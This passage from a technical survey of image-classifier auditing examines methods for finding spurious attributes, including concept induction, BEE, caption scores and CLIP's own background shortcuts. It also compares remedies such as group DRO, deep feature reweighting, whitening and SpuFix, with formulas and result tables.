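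The original head changed its label only in some cases, so a finding about the sparse head may not apply to the network that a developer uses. Annotators also judged a smaller share of the sparse head's patterns to be spurious, so an audit of the sparse head could understate the original's reliance on spurious patterns. In a classifier of toxic comments, however, the finding applied to both heads. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments changed the label to "non-toxic" 74.4% of the time with the sparse head and 62.2% with the original.

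### Describing neurons by measured properties

Annotators are little help when a feature responds to something people don't readily notice, such as soil texture in one corner of a field photograph. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (November 2026), Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi searched automatically for descriptions of such features.

One study started from the suspicious finding that networks trained on whole photographs of crops and weeds could often name the class from a patch of 20 × 20 pixels, even though most patches showed little or nothing of the plant. On WeedCrop, a dataset with two classes, accuracy on patches was between 85.6% and 92.4%. Unequal class sizes explained only part of the patch accuracy across the datasets.

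To describe what the neurons responded to, the researchers measured up to 338 properties of each patch, such as edge strength and texture coarseness. They divided each property's range into intervals and recorded the results in an ontology, a structured vocabulary that a program can reason with. For each neuron, they collected the patches that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to 20% or less. They then ran concept induction for up to 60 seconds to search for a logical expression that covered the strongly activating patches and excluded the weakly activating ones. Such an expression might be "the third texture measurement lies between 0.105 and 0.150".

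The researchers tested each expression on patches that the search had not used. They accepted an expression if patches that fitted it activated the neuron significantly more than patches that didn't, and if the fitting patch had the higher activation in at least about two thirds of comparisons between a fitting and a non-fitting patch. Of 48,013 neuron-expression pairs, 13,164 (27.4%) passed. Expressions about edges passed most often, at 64.5%.

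The pass rate fell from 40.2% in the middle layers to 12.0% in the deepest ones. The method therefore explains least in the layers closest to the head, where an auditor most needs an explanation. The pass rate also doesn't indicate how strongly a network relies on context. It was lowest (19.2%) for cassava pictures, where the networks relied heavily on context, and highest (40.5%) for sugarcane pictures, where they relied on it only moderately.

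This method also relies on a list, because the researchers chose the properties and a language model, Claude Sonnet, decided which of them to test at each layer. The expressions are also hard to use, because someone has to work out whether an unusual texture measurement comes from soil, shadow or the noise of a particular camera.

### Words close to a class's weights

When the encoder places pictures and captions in the same space, as CLIP does, an auditor can compare the head's weights with words directly. In an earlier, related approach, *Finding Spuriously Correlated Visual Attributes* (Teotia, Mao and Vondrick, 2022) converted a network's features into named attributes and trained a linear classifier on them, so that the classifier's weights linked attributes to classes. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) compares words with the weights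 of the head itself, using a method called BEE (originally WASP).

The method initializes each class's weights to CLIP's embedding of the class name, such as "fire truck", and then trains them on ImageNet. If firefighters often appear beside fire trucks in the training pictures, the weights for "fire truck" should move towards the embedding of "firemen".

For candidate words, a captioning model describes the training pictures and a keyword extractor picks out frequent phrases. A language model and a dictionary then remove everything related to any of the classes. Each remaining phrase gets a score for each class:

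score = w(class) · q − the lowest w(any class) · q

Here w is a class's weight vector after training and q is the phrase's embedding. As an example with invented figures, if the product of w and q for "firemen" is 0.30 with "fire truck" and 0.05 with the class it fits least, the phrase's score for "fire truck" is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. The method sorts the phrases by score and cuts off the list where the scores stop falling steeply.

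To test three of the phrases, the researchers generated 1,000 pictures for each description below and checked them by hand. The classifier was a version of CLIP trained further on ImageNet.

| Description of the pictures | Correct label | Label that the phrase should induce |
|---|---|---|
| A peafowl | 100.0% | fire truck, 0.0% |
| Firemen and a peafowl | 5.3% | fire truck, 93.4% |
| A Bernese mountain dog | 99.8% | American lobster, 0.0% |
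| Shrimp and pasta near a Bernese mountain dog | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |
| A Mexican hairless dog | 47.5% | crossword, 0.0% |
| A man reading a newspaper with the dog in his lap | 0.9% | crossword, 36.6% |

The last column is better evidence than accuracy, because adding people or food also makes the animal smaller or partly hides it, which would lower accuracy whatever was added. Hiding part of a peafowl doesn't explain the label "fire truck", which 93.4% of the pictures with firemen received. The lobster result is weaker. ImageNet also has a class for carbonara, so some of the other labels for the dog with pasta may have been reasonable.

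The scores use only the weights after training, so they don't measure how the weights moved during training, which is the idea behind the method. "Firemen" was probably close to "fire truck" in CLIP's space before ImageNet training began. Subtracting each phrase's score under the starting weights would show what training added. Păduraru and colleagues argue that most of these associations come from ImageNet, since the same pictures also mislead networks that never used CLIP. In the pictures of firemen with a peafowl, a ResNet-50 recognised the peafowl 30.1% of the time and a large vision transformer 55.9%, although both had recognised every peafowl pictured alone.

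Three cases don't show how many of the listed phrases matter, so the researchers also ran a broader test. They took three datasets, removed every exception, such as waterbirds on land, and retrained the head with a penalty that kept all classes equally close to the listed phrases. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background rose from 43.2% to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% when the penalty used random phrases. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 18.6% to 31.3%. On CelebA, a collection of faces, it rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

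The search doesn't need misclassified images, which helps when the test set has none that would expose a shortcut, such as a peafowl among firemen. But removing every phrase related to a class also removes many real shortcuts, because a spurious attribute of one class is often a core attribute of another. For example, the filter would probably remove the car body, which misled networks about car wheels.

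### Nouns and adjectives from captions

Captions can also provide attributes for a classifier whose weights are out of reach. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, had a vision-language model write a short caption for every training picture. They kept the nouns and adjectives, dropped words that appeared fewer than ten times, and scored each pairing of a class with a word:

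score = tanh | log (accuracy with the word / accuracy without it) |

Both accuracies are measured on pictures of the same class. If a classifier recognises 95% of the waterbirds whose captions mention water and 60% of the others, the score is 0.43. A score of 0 means that the word makes no difference to accuracy, and the highest possible score is 1.

Taking the absolute value gives high scores to words that lower accuracy as well as words that raise it. On Waterbirds, the ten highest-scoring words for landbirds included "pool", "boat", "pond", "surfboard" and "beach", which all suggest the wrong kind of bird. For waterbirds they included "forest", "tree" and "branch". Nobody had told the software that backgrounds mattered, although the dataset's creators had deliberately made the correlation between background and bird type strong. The waterbird list also contained "front", "middle" and "photo",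 which aren't plausible attributes, so a person still has to sort the results.

Zheng and colleagues compute the scores on the training pictures, which can hide a shortcut. A classifier that has memorised every white truck in the training set gets them all right, with or without text, so the score for text is 0. Using held-out pictures would avoid this. The score is also 0 when every picture of a class has the attribute, because there are no pictures without it to compare.

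The method cannot find attributes that the captions omit. According to the paper, captioning models typically leave out size and orientation. A dozen-word caption about a lorry on a motorway may well leave out the lettering too. Captions can also be wrong, as in the paper's example of a lemon on a tree described as a yellow bird. A consistent mistake of this kind might still be useful because it groups similar pictures, but the resulting word would mislead readers.

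### Coloured patches in skin pictures

A captioning model usually mentions what people usually mention. In 2026, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, trained a vision-language model to describe what distinguishes a picture from others instead. The model writes several descriptions of each picture. CLIP then compares each description with the picture and with the rest of a batch of 1,300:

reward = log ( e^(match with its own picture / τ) / sum of e^(match with each picture / τ) )

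The constant τ controls how strongly small differences in the match affect the reward. "A photo of a bird" fits many bird pictures about equally well, so it gets a low reward, while "a red patch behind the eye" gets a higher one if few other birds have one. Training makes the model more likely to write descriptions like its best-scoring ones. The researchers repeated the cycle ten times, using only unlabelled nature photographs.

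They then applied the model, without further training, to 29,967 pictures of skin lesions from the ISIC collection. Some contain coloured calibration patches, which appear with benign lesions. The model received no information about the patches, but its descriptions included "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch".

Xiang and colleagues used such descriptions to find the affected training pictures. Of the pictures they flagged, 95.5% contained a patch, and they flagged 83.4% of all the pictures with one. They removed the flagged pictures and retrained a linear classifier. To measure its reliance on patches, they inserted a patch into pictures of malignant lesions that it had recognised. The patch caused an error in 74.9% of cases before the filtering and 59.9% afterwards.

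So a patch still misled the classifier more than half the time. This may be partly because the filter missed some patches, and training a classifier without any patches would show how much those contributed. Both error rates come from the same trained description model, so they show the effect of removing pictures, but not whether the model needed its special training to notice the patches.

The model proposed the descriptions unprompted, but the researchers used labels showing which pictures had patches to decide which groups of descriptions to filter on. If a collection's problem were unknown, a person would have to notice that "orange circular marker" is odd among thousands of phrases about skin. Counting how often each phrase accompanies benign and malignant lesions would help, though it requires the class labels.

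### What the methods need and what they miss

| Method | Labels or descriptions | Access to the classifier | Work left for people | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from filters, Padalkar and colleagues | outlined and named regions | filter outputs | reading the rules | attributes without a named region |
| Sparse head, Wong and colleagues | class labels | embeddings | naming each feature from pictures | features that only the original head uses |
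| Concept induction, Dalal and colleagues | measured image properties | neuron activations | translating measurements into visible things | objects, and most of what the deepest layers respond to |
| BEE, Păduraru and colleagues | class labels and captions | embeddings that match text | checking the word lists | anything related to another class |
| Caption scores, Zheng and colleagues | class labels and captions | predicted labels | discarding meaningless words | whatever captions omit, such as size |
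| Trained descriptions, Xiang and colleagues | none for proposing attributes | none for proposing attributes | choosing the suspicious descriptions | whether a classifier uses the attribute |

Computing time rarely limits this kind of audit. For ImageNet, BEE's captioning and other preparation took 12 hours on a single graphics card, and training a head for each additional encoder took about two minutes. The human work is harder to reduce, because somebody has to judge whether each attribute belongs to the class.

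The methods in the last two rows suit different stages of development. Trained descriptions can reveal a problem in a collection of pictures before any classifier exists. Caption scores require a finished classifier, but they work even if it returns only a label, as a commercial service might. The first four methods require access to the network's internals, but they can detect a feature that no caption mentions, as long as somebody can then recognise it. All six methods may fail on an attribute that has no common name.

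Lettering on trucks would be a good test for these methods, because a network can easily detect it but captions may not mention it. A filter or a feature in a sparse head might respond strongly to lettering, while BEE could report it only if words such as "logo" or "writing" appeared in enough captions. With any of these methods, the auditor would still have to change the lettering in some pictures and see whether the classifier's label changed, as the researchers did with the fences, the firemen and the patches.

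## When does an attribute audit give the wrong verdict?

A classifier that recognises trucks only by their lettering could pass Mangal and colleagues' audit, because their list of acceptable evidence for "truck" includes text. An audit can also give the wrong verdict even with a perfect list. The score labelled "wheels" may measure whole vehicles rather than wheels, the vision-language model that measures the attributes may itself use shortcuts, or the classifier may rely on a feature that has no name.

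### Who decides what counts as evidence

Mangal and colleagues' list counts an attribute as relevant to a class if it appears in enough of the class's training pictures, with the cut-off at 70%. But a spurious attribute also becomes more useful to a classifier the more often it appears with a class, so the rule accepts the most common spurious attributes and rejects only the rarer ones. A copyright tag on a fifth of the horse pictures would count as irrelevant, but would become acceptable evidence if it were on four fifths of them, even though it would then be more useful to the classifier.

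For frogs, the only relevant attribute is "wet". The audit has 17 rules for the class, each ranking "wet" above another attribute, such as wings or ears, and a classifier could satisfy them by recognising ponds. RIVAL10 has no attribute for webbed feet or a wide mouth, so no choice of threshold would produce a good list of relevant attributes for frogs.

The rule also rejects genuine parts that are often out of view. Cats have tails, but "tail" isn't on the cat list, presumably because many of the photographs don't show one. This makes ears > tail a rule for cats, and a photograph of a cat from behind could break it even if the classifier is sound.

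Mangal and colleagues used the 70% rule in place of lists that they expect experts to supply in practice. If an expert moved text to the irrelevant attributes for trucks, twelve rules such as text > ears would disappear and five new ones, including wheels > text, would appear, leaving 65 rules instead of 72. But correcting the list would not be enough to reveal that a classifier's truck score depended on text, because CLIP's scores for text on trucks seem to be too low, so the new rules would probably hold for most trucks anyway.

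Canizales and colleagues had the language model Gemini 3 Pro judge relevance, and they describe water in pictures of ships as spurious. Under the 70% rule, however, "wet" is acceptable evidence for "ship". Relying on water would therefore count against a classifier in their audit but in its favour in an audit that uses the 70% rule.

A language model can sort far more words than an expert would have patience for, but its sorting also needs checking. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) warn in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* that language models asked to propose attributes for a class sometimes list ones that are irrelevant or can't be seen in a picture. Classifiers built on such lists have used these attributes anyway.

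It can be hard for anyone to decide whether an attribute is spurious. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, give the example of a classifier that misses taxis that aren't yellow. They treat yellow as a healthy attribute that the classifier overemphasises, and water behind a boat as a spurious one. Accuracy drops in the same way when either is missing, so they leave the decision to a person who knows the subject. Even then, people might disagree about the taxis, because yellow is the usual colour in New York but not in London.

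The best safeguard is to write the list before looking at how often each attribute occurs, and to ask of each attribute what Singla and Feizi asked their annotators, whether it is part of the object. An auditor can then compare the verdicts under several lists. For strength predicates this takes almost no extra work, because the grids that Hu and colleagues computed already contain every pair of attributes, and the auditor only changes which pairs should hold.

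### Detectors that look in the wrong place

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first predicts a number for each named attribute (a "concept") and then computes the class from those numbers, usually with a weighted sum. An auditor can read the weights and can correct a wrong attribute by hand to see how the label changes. These checks are informative only if each number depends on the attribute it is named after, such as wheels.

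Early evidence suggested that attribute detectors often don't respond to the part of the image they are named after. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used heat maps to see which parts of a bird picture affected each attribute. The "wing" detector responded to the entire bird, and the "leg color" detector did not respond to the leg. Several heat-map methods gave similar results for leg color, but the researchers suspected that these methods might be unsuitable for concept bottleneck models.

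*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) gives the example of a "red fruit" detector that responds to a fruit bowl. The paper argues that this makes the explanation false, even if using the bowl improves the detector's accuracy because bowls usually contain fruit. If the classifier's label depends on "red fruit" and "red fruit" depends on the bowl, an auditor who reads the weights will accept red fruit as the evidence even when the picture contains none.

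*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) tested whether attribute detectors respond to the right part of the bird in CUB, a collection of bird photographs with marked body parts. For each attribute, the researchers compared the point where the detector responded most strongly with the position of the correct part. About 95% of these points fell within a loose distance limit, so the detectors were at least responding to the bird. But the point was closer to the correct part than to another part of the same bird in 51.9% of comparisons for one model and 56.9% for another, where guessing would give about 50%.

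The first model learned from labels that were the same for every picture of a species, while the second had separate labels for each picture. If every picture of a species has the label "black legs", including those where grass hides the legs, a detector can get the label right by recognising the species from its head. Separate labels reduce this incentive, but the second model's result shows that they don't eliminate it. Tails and legs were especially difficult, with fewer than 9% of the points for these parts close enough under a strict distance limit.

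A "wheels" detector trained on RIVAL10 could similarly score well by recognising road vehicles without responding to wheels at all, since wheels are common only in the truck and car classes. One of Canizales and colleagues' checks is consistent with this. On pictures with wheels and no ears, their wheel detector averaged 0.92. After they mapped the embeddings to CLIP's space, erased wheels there and mapped them back, it still averaged 0.79. Erasing ears instead gave 0.84, so erasing wheels lowered the score only slightly more than erasing an irrelevant attribute. The erasure may have left most of the wheel information in place, or the detector may have been responding to the rest of the vehicle, and the check can't distinguish between these explanations.

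### Attributes labelled by vision-language models

Labelling attributes by hand is expensive, so many recent concept bottleneck models get their labels from a vision-language model. Some use CLIP's similarity between a picture and an attribute's name, some use a model's answer to whether the attribute is present, and some use an object detector that accepts written descriptions. Debole and colleagues compared such models with human labels on birds, celebrity faces and computer-generated shapes. The vision-language models' labels could differ considerably from the human ones, even when experts had written the list of attributes. The bottleneck models could also predict the class correctly from poor attributes, so good accuracy did not imply that the attributes were right.

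An attribute audit can give the wrong verdict because of leakage, where an attribute's score contains information about something else that helps predict the class. For example, neither trucks nor cars have ears, so if a detector's ear scores separate trucks from cars, they must contain other information.

Debole and colleagues turn this idea into a measurement. They sort the attributes by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first. They then train two simple classifiers on the first attribute, the first two, the first three and so on, one using the true labels and the other using the detectors' scores. For each number of attributes, the gap is

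gap = F1 with detector scores − F1 with true labels

where F1 is a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall. The leakage score counts negative gaps as zero:

leakage = average gap / (1 − average F1 with true labels)

If the true labels give an average F1 of 0.4 and the average gap is 0.3, the leakage is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. A score of 0 means the detectors never gave the classifier more information about the class than the true labels did. The test needs true labels, which RIVAL10 has for its 18 attributes but not for the hundreds of caption words in later audits.

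Missing labels cause a different problem. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examined a setup in which a detector, OWLv2, checks each training picture only for attributes associated with its class. The original training procedure records all other attributes as absent. If the list of attributes for trucks left out text, every truck would be labeled as having no text, even if it had large lettering.

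The researchers checked a sample by eye and found that 90.7% of the attributes OWLv2 had reported were present. But among attributes that OWLv2 had not been asked about and to which the model responded strongly, 72.9% were also present, so many of the recorded absences were wrong. These attributes were the most likely to be present, so the 72.9% figure doesn't apply to all the unchecked attributes.

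The paper recommends treating unchecked attributes as unknown by leaving them out of the training loss. On ImageNet, with 4,751 attributes, this gave 81.4% accuracy, compared with 81.9% when unchecked attributes counted as absent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have slightly preferred the version with the false labels. Removing the unchecked attributes from the recommended version changed 30.6% of its predictions but lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points.

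*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) presents a model intended to correct the detectors themselves. Raising the wheels number by hand may fix the label of one picture, but the detector will use the same wrong evidence in the next. The paper's model makes a map of the evidence for each attribute and passes the map's average to the classifier. Training encourages positive evidence inside the region people outlined for the attribute and suppresses evidence outside it.

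RIVAL10's outlines would make this possible for wheels, ears and text, but would help less with whole-object attributes such as metallic and rectangular. Evidence located on the wheel could still include information about the rest of the vehicle, because networks move information between positions in their later layers. A direct test would compare the detector's scores for trucks with visible wheels, the same trucks with the wheels painted out, and wheels that aren't attached to a vehicle.

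### CLIP's own shortcuts

Audits that use CLIP to measure attributes depend on CLIP recognising those attributes for the right reasons. In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested whether it does this for the ImageNet classes. They used an object detector to find other things in the pictures and compared CLIP's accuracy with and without each of them. The table shows the examples they selected for a ResNet-50 version of CLIP.

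| Class | Accompanying attribute | Class often predicted instead | Fall in accuracy without the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby pacifier | baby | water bottle | 62.1 points |
| Can opener | can | letter opener | 45.2 points |
| Eraser | hand | pencil case | 18.5 points |
| Whistle | ring | padlock | 15.2 points |
| Pencil sharpener | pencil | pencil case | 8.4 points |

The paper's text puts the gap for pacifiers at about 69 points. This gap is among the largest the search found, but a pacifier in a baby's mouth may also differ in size and angle from one on a table. The same model recognised landbirds 93.4% of the time on land backgrounds and 44.9% on water, but it didn't have the usual difficulty with blond men in CelebA. CLIP's shortcuts therefore differ in part from those of ordinary classifiers, and an auditor can't assume that a familiar list covers them.

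The ResNet-50 version is old, but newer versions also use backgrounds. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, in *Concept Regions Matter*, tested 18 models of the CLIP type. Their method groups similar patches of a picture and blocks attention to one group at a time in every layer. The importance of a group is

fall in similarity when the group is blocked / sum of the falls for all groups

with similarity measured between the picture and the caption for the predicted class. If the important groups lie mostly outside the object, the researchers attribute an error to the background.

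They attributed 9.1% of the ImageNet errors made by the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP to the background and 46.6% to confusions between similar classes, such as two species of ape. They then used an image generator to place objects from 33 classes in 20 kinds of surroundings, and the background share of errors rose to 15.6%. When they also made the object smaller, the share reached 33.9% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the version that Mangal and colleagues used in their audit.

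These figures cover only errors, but a correct label can depend on the background too, as when CLIP recognised a water ouzel, a small river bird, by the water around it. The results also concern whole objects, whereas an audit uses CLIP to score parts such as wheels and ears. These parts occupy less of the picture than a truck or a cat, so CLIP may rely even more on the surroundings when it scores them, but the experiment didn't test this.

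Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs hold only relative to CLIP's measurements. They verify only attributes that CLIP represents well, and they expect the measurements to improve as vision-language models grow. The restriction prevents some false proofs, but it leaves the audit without a verdict on attributes such as text. Agarwal and colleagues' results give little reason to rely on size alone. In the varied surroundings, the background share of errors was 17.8% for ViT-bigG, one of the largest models tested, and 15.6% for OpenAI's much smaller ViT-B/16.

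A shortcut that CLIP shares with the audited classifier is particularly hard to detect. When Hu and colleagues attributed ResNet18's errors to either the encoder or the head, they had to leave out the 18 pictures that CLIP also misclassified. Those are the pictures on which a shared shortcut is most likely to have caused the error.

### Evidence without a name

A camera leaves barely noticeable traces in a photograph. JPEG compression, for instance, discards fine detail in small blocks, in a pattern that depends on the quality setting. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated why image encoders carry such traces. They suspected that the traces help predict what a picture shows, because people photograph different things with different equipment and settings. In LAION, photographs of football have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and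 exposure times differ between birds and kitchens.

To test the explanation, they planted a correlation between JPEG settings and class in ImageNet. They defined 22 combinations of settings and randomly assigned one to each class. Each training picture received its class's settings with probability p and random settings otherwise. At p = 0 the settings carried no information about the class, and at p = 100% every picture had its class's settings.

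They measured the effect on a method that labels a picture by finding the most similar training pictures. In one condition, the training pictures of the correct class had the same JPEG settings as the test picture and all the others had different settings. In the other condition, this was reversed. The effect of the settings is the difference

| accuracy when the correct class shares the settings − accuracy when the other classes share them |

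If the two accuracies were 75% and 70%, the JPEG settings would account for 5 points. The difference between the accuracies grew as p increased. When the correlation was strong, accuracy fell on ordinary test pictures but rose on those with the same planted correlation, so a test set from the same source would have hidden the problem. The networks also became better at identifying the camera's make and whether a picture had been resized, although the researchers had planted only JPEG settings.

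The natural correlations are weaker. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between JPEG settings and class is 0.047 in standard ImageNet and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Encoders trained on ImageNet-21k were consistently more sensitive to the settings, but small differences in training could have contributed. In a controlled experiment with LAION pictures, strengthening the correlation between camera settings and topic also made encoders more sensitive to those settings.

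This kind of evidence would be very hard to find with an audit based on caption words. Canizales and colleagues include the captions "a blurry photo" and "a jpeg corrupted photo" of each attribute, but they average over the captions to cancel out picture quality rather than test for it.

Erasing every listed attribute at once is a partial check, because if the label stays the same, the classifier must be using evidence that isn't on the list. But a changed label doesn't show that the classifier used only the listed attributes. Erasing 300 attributes can remove 300 of the 512 independent directions in ResNet18's mapped embedding, along with any unlisted information that overlaps with them, such as traces of the camera.

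### Explanations when nobody knows what to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect. They planted artefacts in training pictures, confirmed that the resulting models relied on those artefacts, and then tried three kinds of explanation: heat maps, tests of a model's sensitivity to named attributes, and rankings of the training pictures that most influenced a prediction.

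None of the three methods was effective when the user didn't know the artefact, and they did especially badly with artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. A heat map that highlights the background doesn't show that the blur matters, and a test of named attributes can find blur only if someone thinks to test for it. Heat maps also appeared to show reliance on an artefact in models that didn't use it.

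*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations of models that have learned a shortcut with explanations of models that haven't. The two conclusions are compatible, because a consistent difference between two sets of heat maps shows that the maps contain information about the shortcut, but a person looking at one model's maps may still miss it. An auditor seldom has a second version of the classifier, known to be free of the shortcut, to compare against.

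### Testing the audit itself

An auditor can use planted shortcuts to test what an audit can detect. For example, a colleague could add a small decal to 80% of the truck pictures and 10% of the others, train a classifier on them, and confirm that it relies on the decal by adding and removing it. The auditor then runs the audit without knowing what the colleague planted. Under the 70% rule, the decal would count as acceptable evidence for "truck", so this test would expose the fault in the list.

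The colleague should also train a classifier on pictures where the decal is equally common in every class. If the audit reports the decal for that classifier too, the report is a false alarm. Repeating the test with weaker correlations, as Stojnić and colleagues did with JPEG settings, shows how strong a shortcut has to be before the audit detects it. Planting a blur or a compression setting is also worthwhile, since an audit that finds decals may miss both.

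The auditor should confirm any audit result by changing real pictures, because erasing an attribute from an embedding can change the label even when removing it from the photograph does not. This happened with Canizales and colleagues' ships. To test text, the auditor could edit a van's lettering, as suggested earlier, and make equally large edits elsewhere on the vehicle as a control. Compression is easier to test, because the auditor only has to save the same picture again with different settings.

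The auditor should also repeat the measurements with a second vision-language model, fitting a new map and computing new attribute directions, because the choice of model affects the results. On Agarwal and colleagues' pictures with varied backgrounds, the share of errors due to the background ranged from 14.0% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to 36.0% for a SigLIP2 model with the same patch size. These errors made up about 7% and 16% of all the pictures, respectively.

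Agreement between two models is weaker evidence if both learned from similar web pictures, as with the carton watermark. A second model trained on a different collection is therefore better than a larger version of the first. If the two models give different results for text, painting out the lettering on a few dozen trucks will be more informative than trying a third model.

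## What can be done about a spurious attribute once it is found?

Suppose edits to real photographs have confirmed that a classifier counts lettering as evidence for "truck". Its developer can change the training pictures, the training loss, the head, a single direction of the embedding, or the rules and word lists that some classifiers use. These remedies require different amounts of labeling beforehand. Researchers usually judge them by worst-group accuracy, which here is the lowest accuracy among four groups: trucks with text, trucks without text, cars with text and cars without text.

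### Supplying the missing pictures

The most direct remedy is to photograph plain white trucks and lettered cars until text is equally common in both classes, so that text alone no longer helps to separate them. Deleting pictures takes less work but is less thorough. The skin classifier that Xiang and colleagues retrained this way still made errors on most pictures with an inserted patch. Deletion also can't help if every truck in the collection has lettering.

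Image generators can produce the missing combinations. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares five remedies, including one of this kind, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). A generator makes a small, realistic change to a training picture that flips the classifier's label. For example, removing the lettering from a truck might flip the label to "car". A teacher, normally a human expert, then decides what the altered picture shows. If it still shows a truck, it joins the training set as a truck without text. If the vehicle has become a car, the method discards the picture because it would usually only enlarge an already large group.

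CFKD needs no attribute labels, so nobody has to know beforehand that lettering is the problem. It can also add images to a group that had none. But the teacher has to judge many images. Delzer and Bender generated four altered versions of each picture, so a collection of 1,000 pictures requires 4,000 verdicts.

### Giving rare groups more weight

If only eight of 400 trucks lack text, they have little influence on the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average over all pictures with the average of the worst group:

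minimise over θ: max over g of [ (1/n_g) × Σ loss(θ, picture i) ]

Here θ denotes the network's weights, n_g is the number of pictures in group g, and the sum is over those pictures. Switching to the worst group at every step makes training unstable, so the usual procedure trains on all groups at once and gives more weight to those whose loss has been high. It can also add C/√n_g to each group's loss, because the network generalises worse on small groups. With C = 1, this adds 0.35 for a group of eight pictures and 0.05 for a group of 392.

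A large network can memorise eight pictures. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce. Developers counter this by stopping training early and penalising large weights heavily. The method also needs a group label for every training and validation picture, so someone has to check each vehicle for text.

### Retraining only the head

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) leaves the encoder unchanged and retrains only the head, using a small set with equally many pictures from each group. This often suffices because an encoder trained on biased pictures may still record cabs and load spaces, while the head gives text too much weight. In the balanced set, text doesn't predict the class, so the head has to use the rest of the embedding. Delzer and Bender report that, in its inventors' experiments, DFR matched methods such as group DRO with a balanced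 set a quarter the size of the training set.

DFR can't recover a core attribute that the encoder never recorded. Shah and colleagues' networks, which classified composite pictures by the digits and ignored the vehicles, may have this problem. The balanced pictures should also be new to the network, because if it has memorised them, their loss is already near zero and retraining barely changes the head.

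In September 2026, Holstege and colleagues reported a remedy for the head that needs no attribute labels. Whitening subtracts the average embedding, rotates the embeddings so that their directions are uncorrelated, and divides each direction by its standard deviation:

z_k = u_k · (x − average) / √λ_k

where x is an embedding, u_k is one of the directions and λ_k is the variance along it. The cost of the head's weights, v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + …, then becomes v₁² + v₂² + …, so a direction is no longer cheap just because the pictures vary a lot along it.

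The researchers prove how this works on artificial data with more noise features than examples. In one setting, the spurious feature matched the label 90% of the time and was five times as large as the core feature. Their formula for very large samples gives a typical contribution to the score of 0.97 for the core feature and 0.02 for the spurious one. Making the spurious feature larger doesn't change these contributions, because its weight shrinks in proportion.

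On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the suspect attribute is negation words. Combining whitening with DFR helped on Waterbirds and made no significant difference on the other two datasets.

Whitening assumes that the directions with the most variation are the spurious ones. The researchers suggest that negation words may not fit this assumption, and may even be needed for the task. With vehicles, the assumption would fail if body size varied more than lettering, and whitening would then make size harder to use and lettering relatively easier.

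### Suppressing one feature

Neuhaus and colleagues corrected individual classes in a finished classifier. They had already split each class score into contributions from separate directions, one of which represented the bird feeder in "hummingbird". Their method, SpuFix, subtracts such a contribution whenever it is positive:

new score = old score − Σ max(α_l, 0)

where α_l is the contribution of direction l and the sum runs over the class's spurious directions. If the feeder adds 4 points to a hummingbird score of 9, the new score is 5. If its contribution is −1, the score stays at 9.

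SpuFix needs no retraining, and no picture labels beyond the 13 hours of inspection that identified the directions. It can be transferred to another network by using the hummingbird training pictures to find the direction there that varies most closely with the feeder's contribution in the first network.

In the network where the researchers had found the directions, the mean AUC on pictures showing only the spurious feature rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. The AUC gains were mostly much smaller in stronger networks. For example, ConvNeXt-L rose from 0.803 to 0.819 and a large CLIP model from 0.912 to 0.914. The first network's gain is probably inflated, because the researchers used the same directions to search for the test pictures.

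SpuFix can stop a classifier from labelling a graffiti-covered wall "freight car", but it does not help the classifier recognise a freight car without graffiti that it previously missed, because SpuFix only subtracts from the class's score.

Two related methods first compute an attribute direction from labelled pictures of a single class, for instance by subtracting the average embedding of trucks without text from that of trucks with text. Using one class keeps the difference between trucks and cars out of the direction. P-ClArC then gives every picture the same amount of the attribute:

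new embedding = a − v(v · a) + v(v · m)

where a is the old embedding, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and m is the average embedding of the pictures without text. This affects every class, so removing water jets to correct "fireboat" would also remove good evidence for "fountain". RR-ClArC instead retrains the network with a penalty on how fast the class scores change along v, and a developer can restrict the penalty to chosen classes.

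### Five remedies on the same classifiers

Delzer and Bender applied DFR, group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD to the same nine biased ResNet-18 networks. Eight of the networks had only 800 training pictures, and their smallest groups had only eight pictures for training and two for validation. The ninth learned to tell growing ovarian follicles from dormant ones in a medical dataset where size was the spurious attribute. The table gives worst-group accuracy with correct group labels, first averaged over all nine tests and then for three of them.

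| Remedy | Labels it needs | Average of nine | Smiling faces, watermark | Tumour tissue, hospital colour | Follicles, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22.3% | 1.0% | 42.1% | 48.1% |
| DFR | groups, for a balanced set | 35.8% | 1.5% | 60.5% | 70.8% |
| Group DRO | groups, for every picture | 48.4% | 42.7% | 75.6% | 66.7% |
| P-ClArC | attribute, for a sample | 47.9% | 14.3% | 65.3% | 66.7% |
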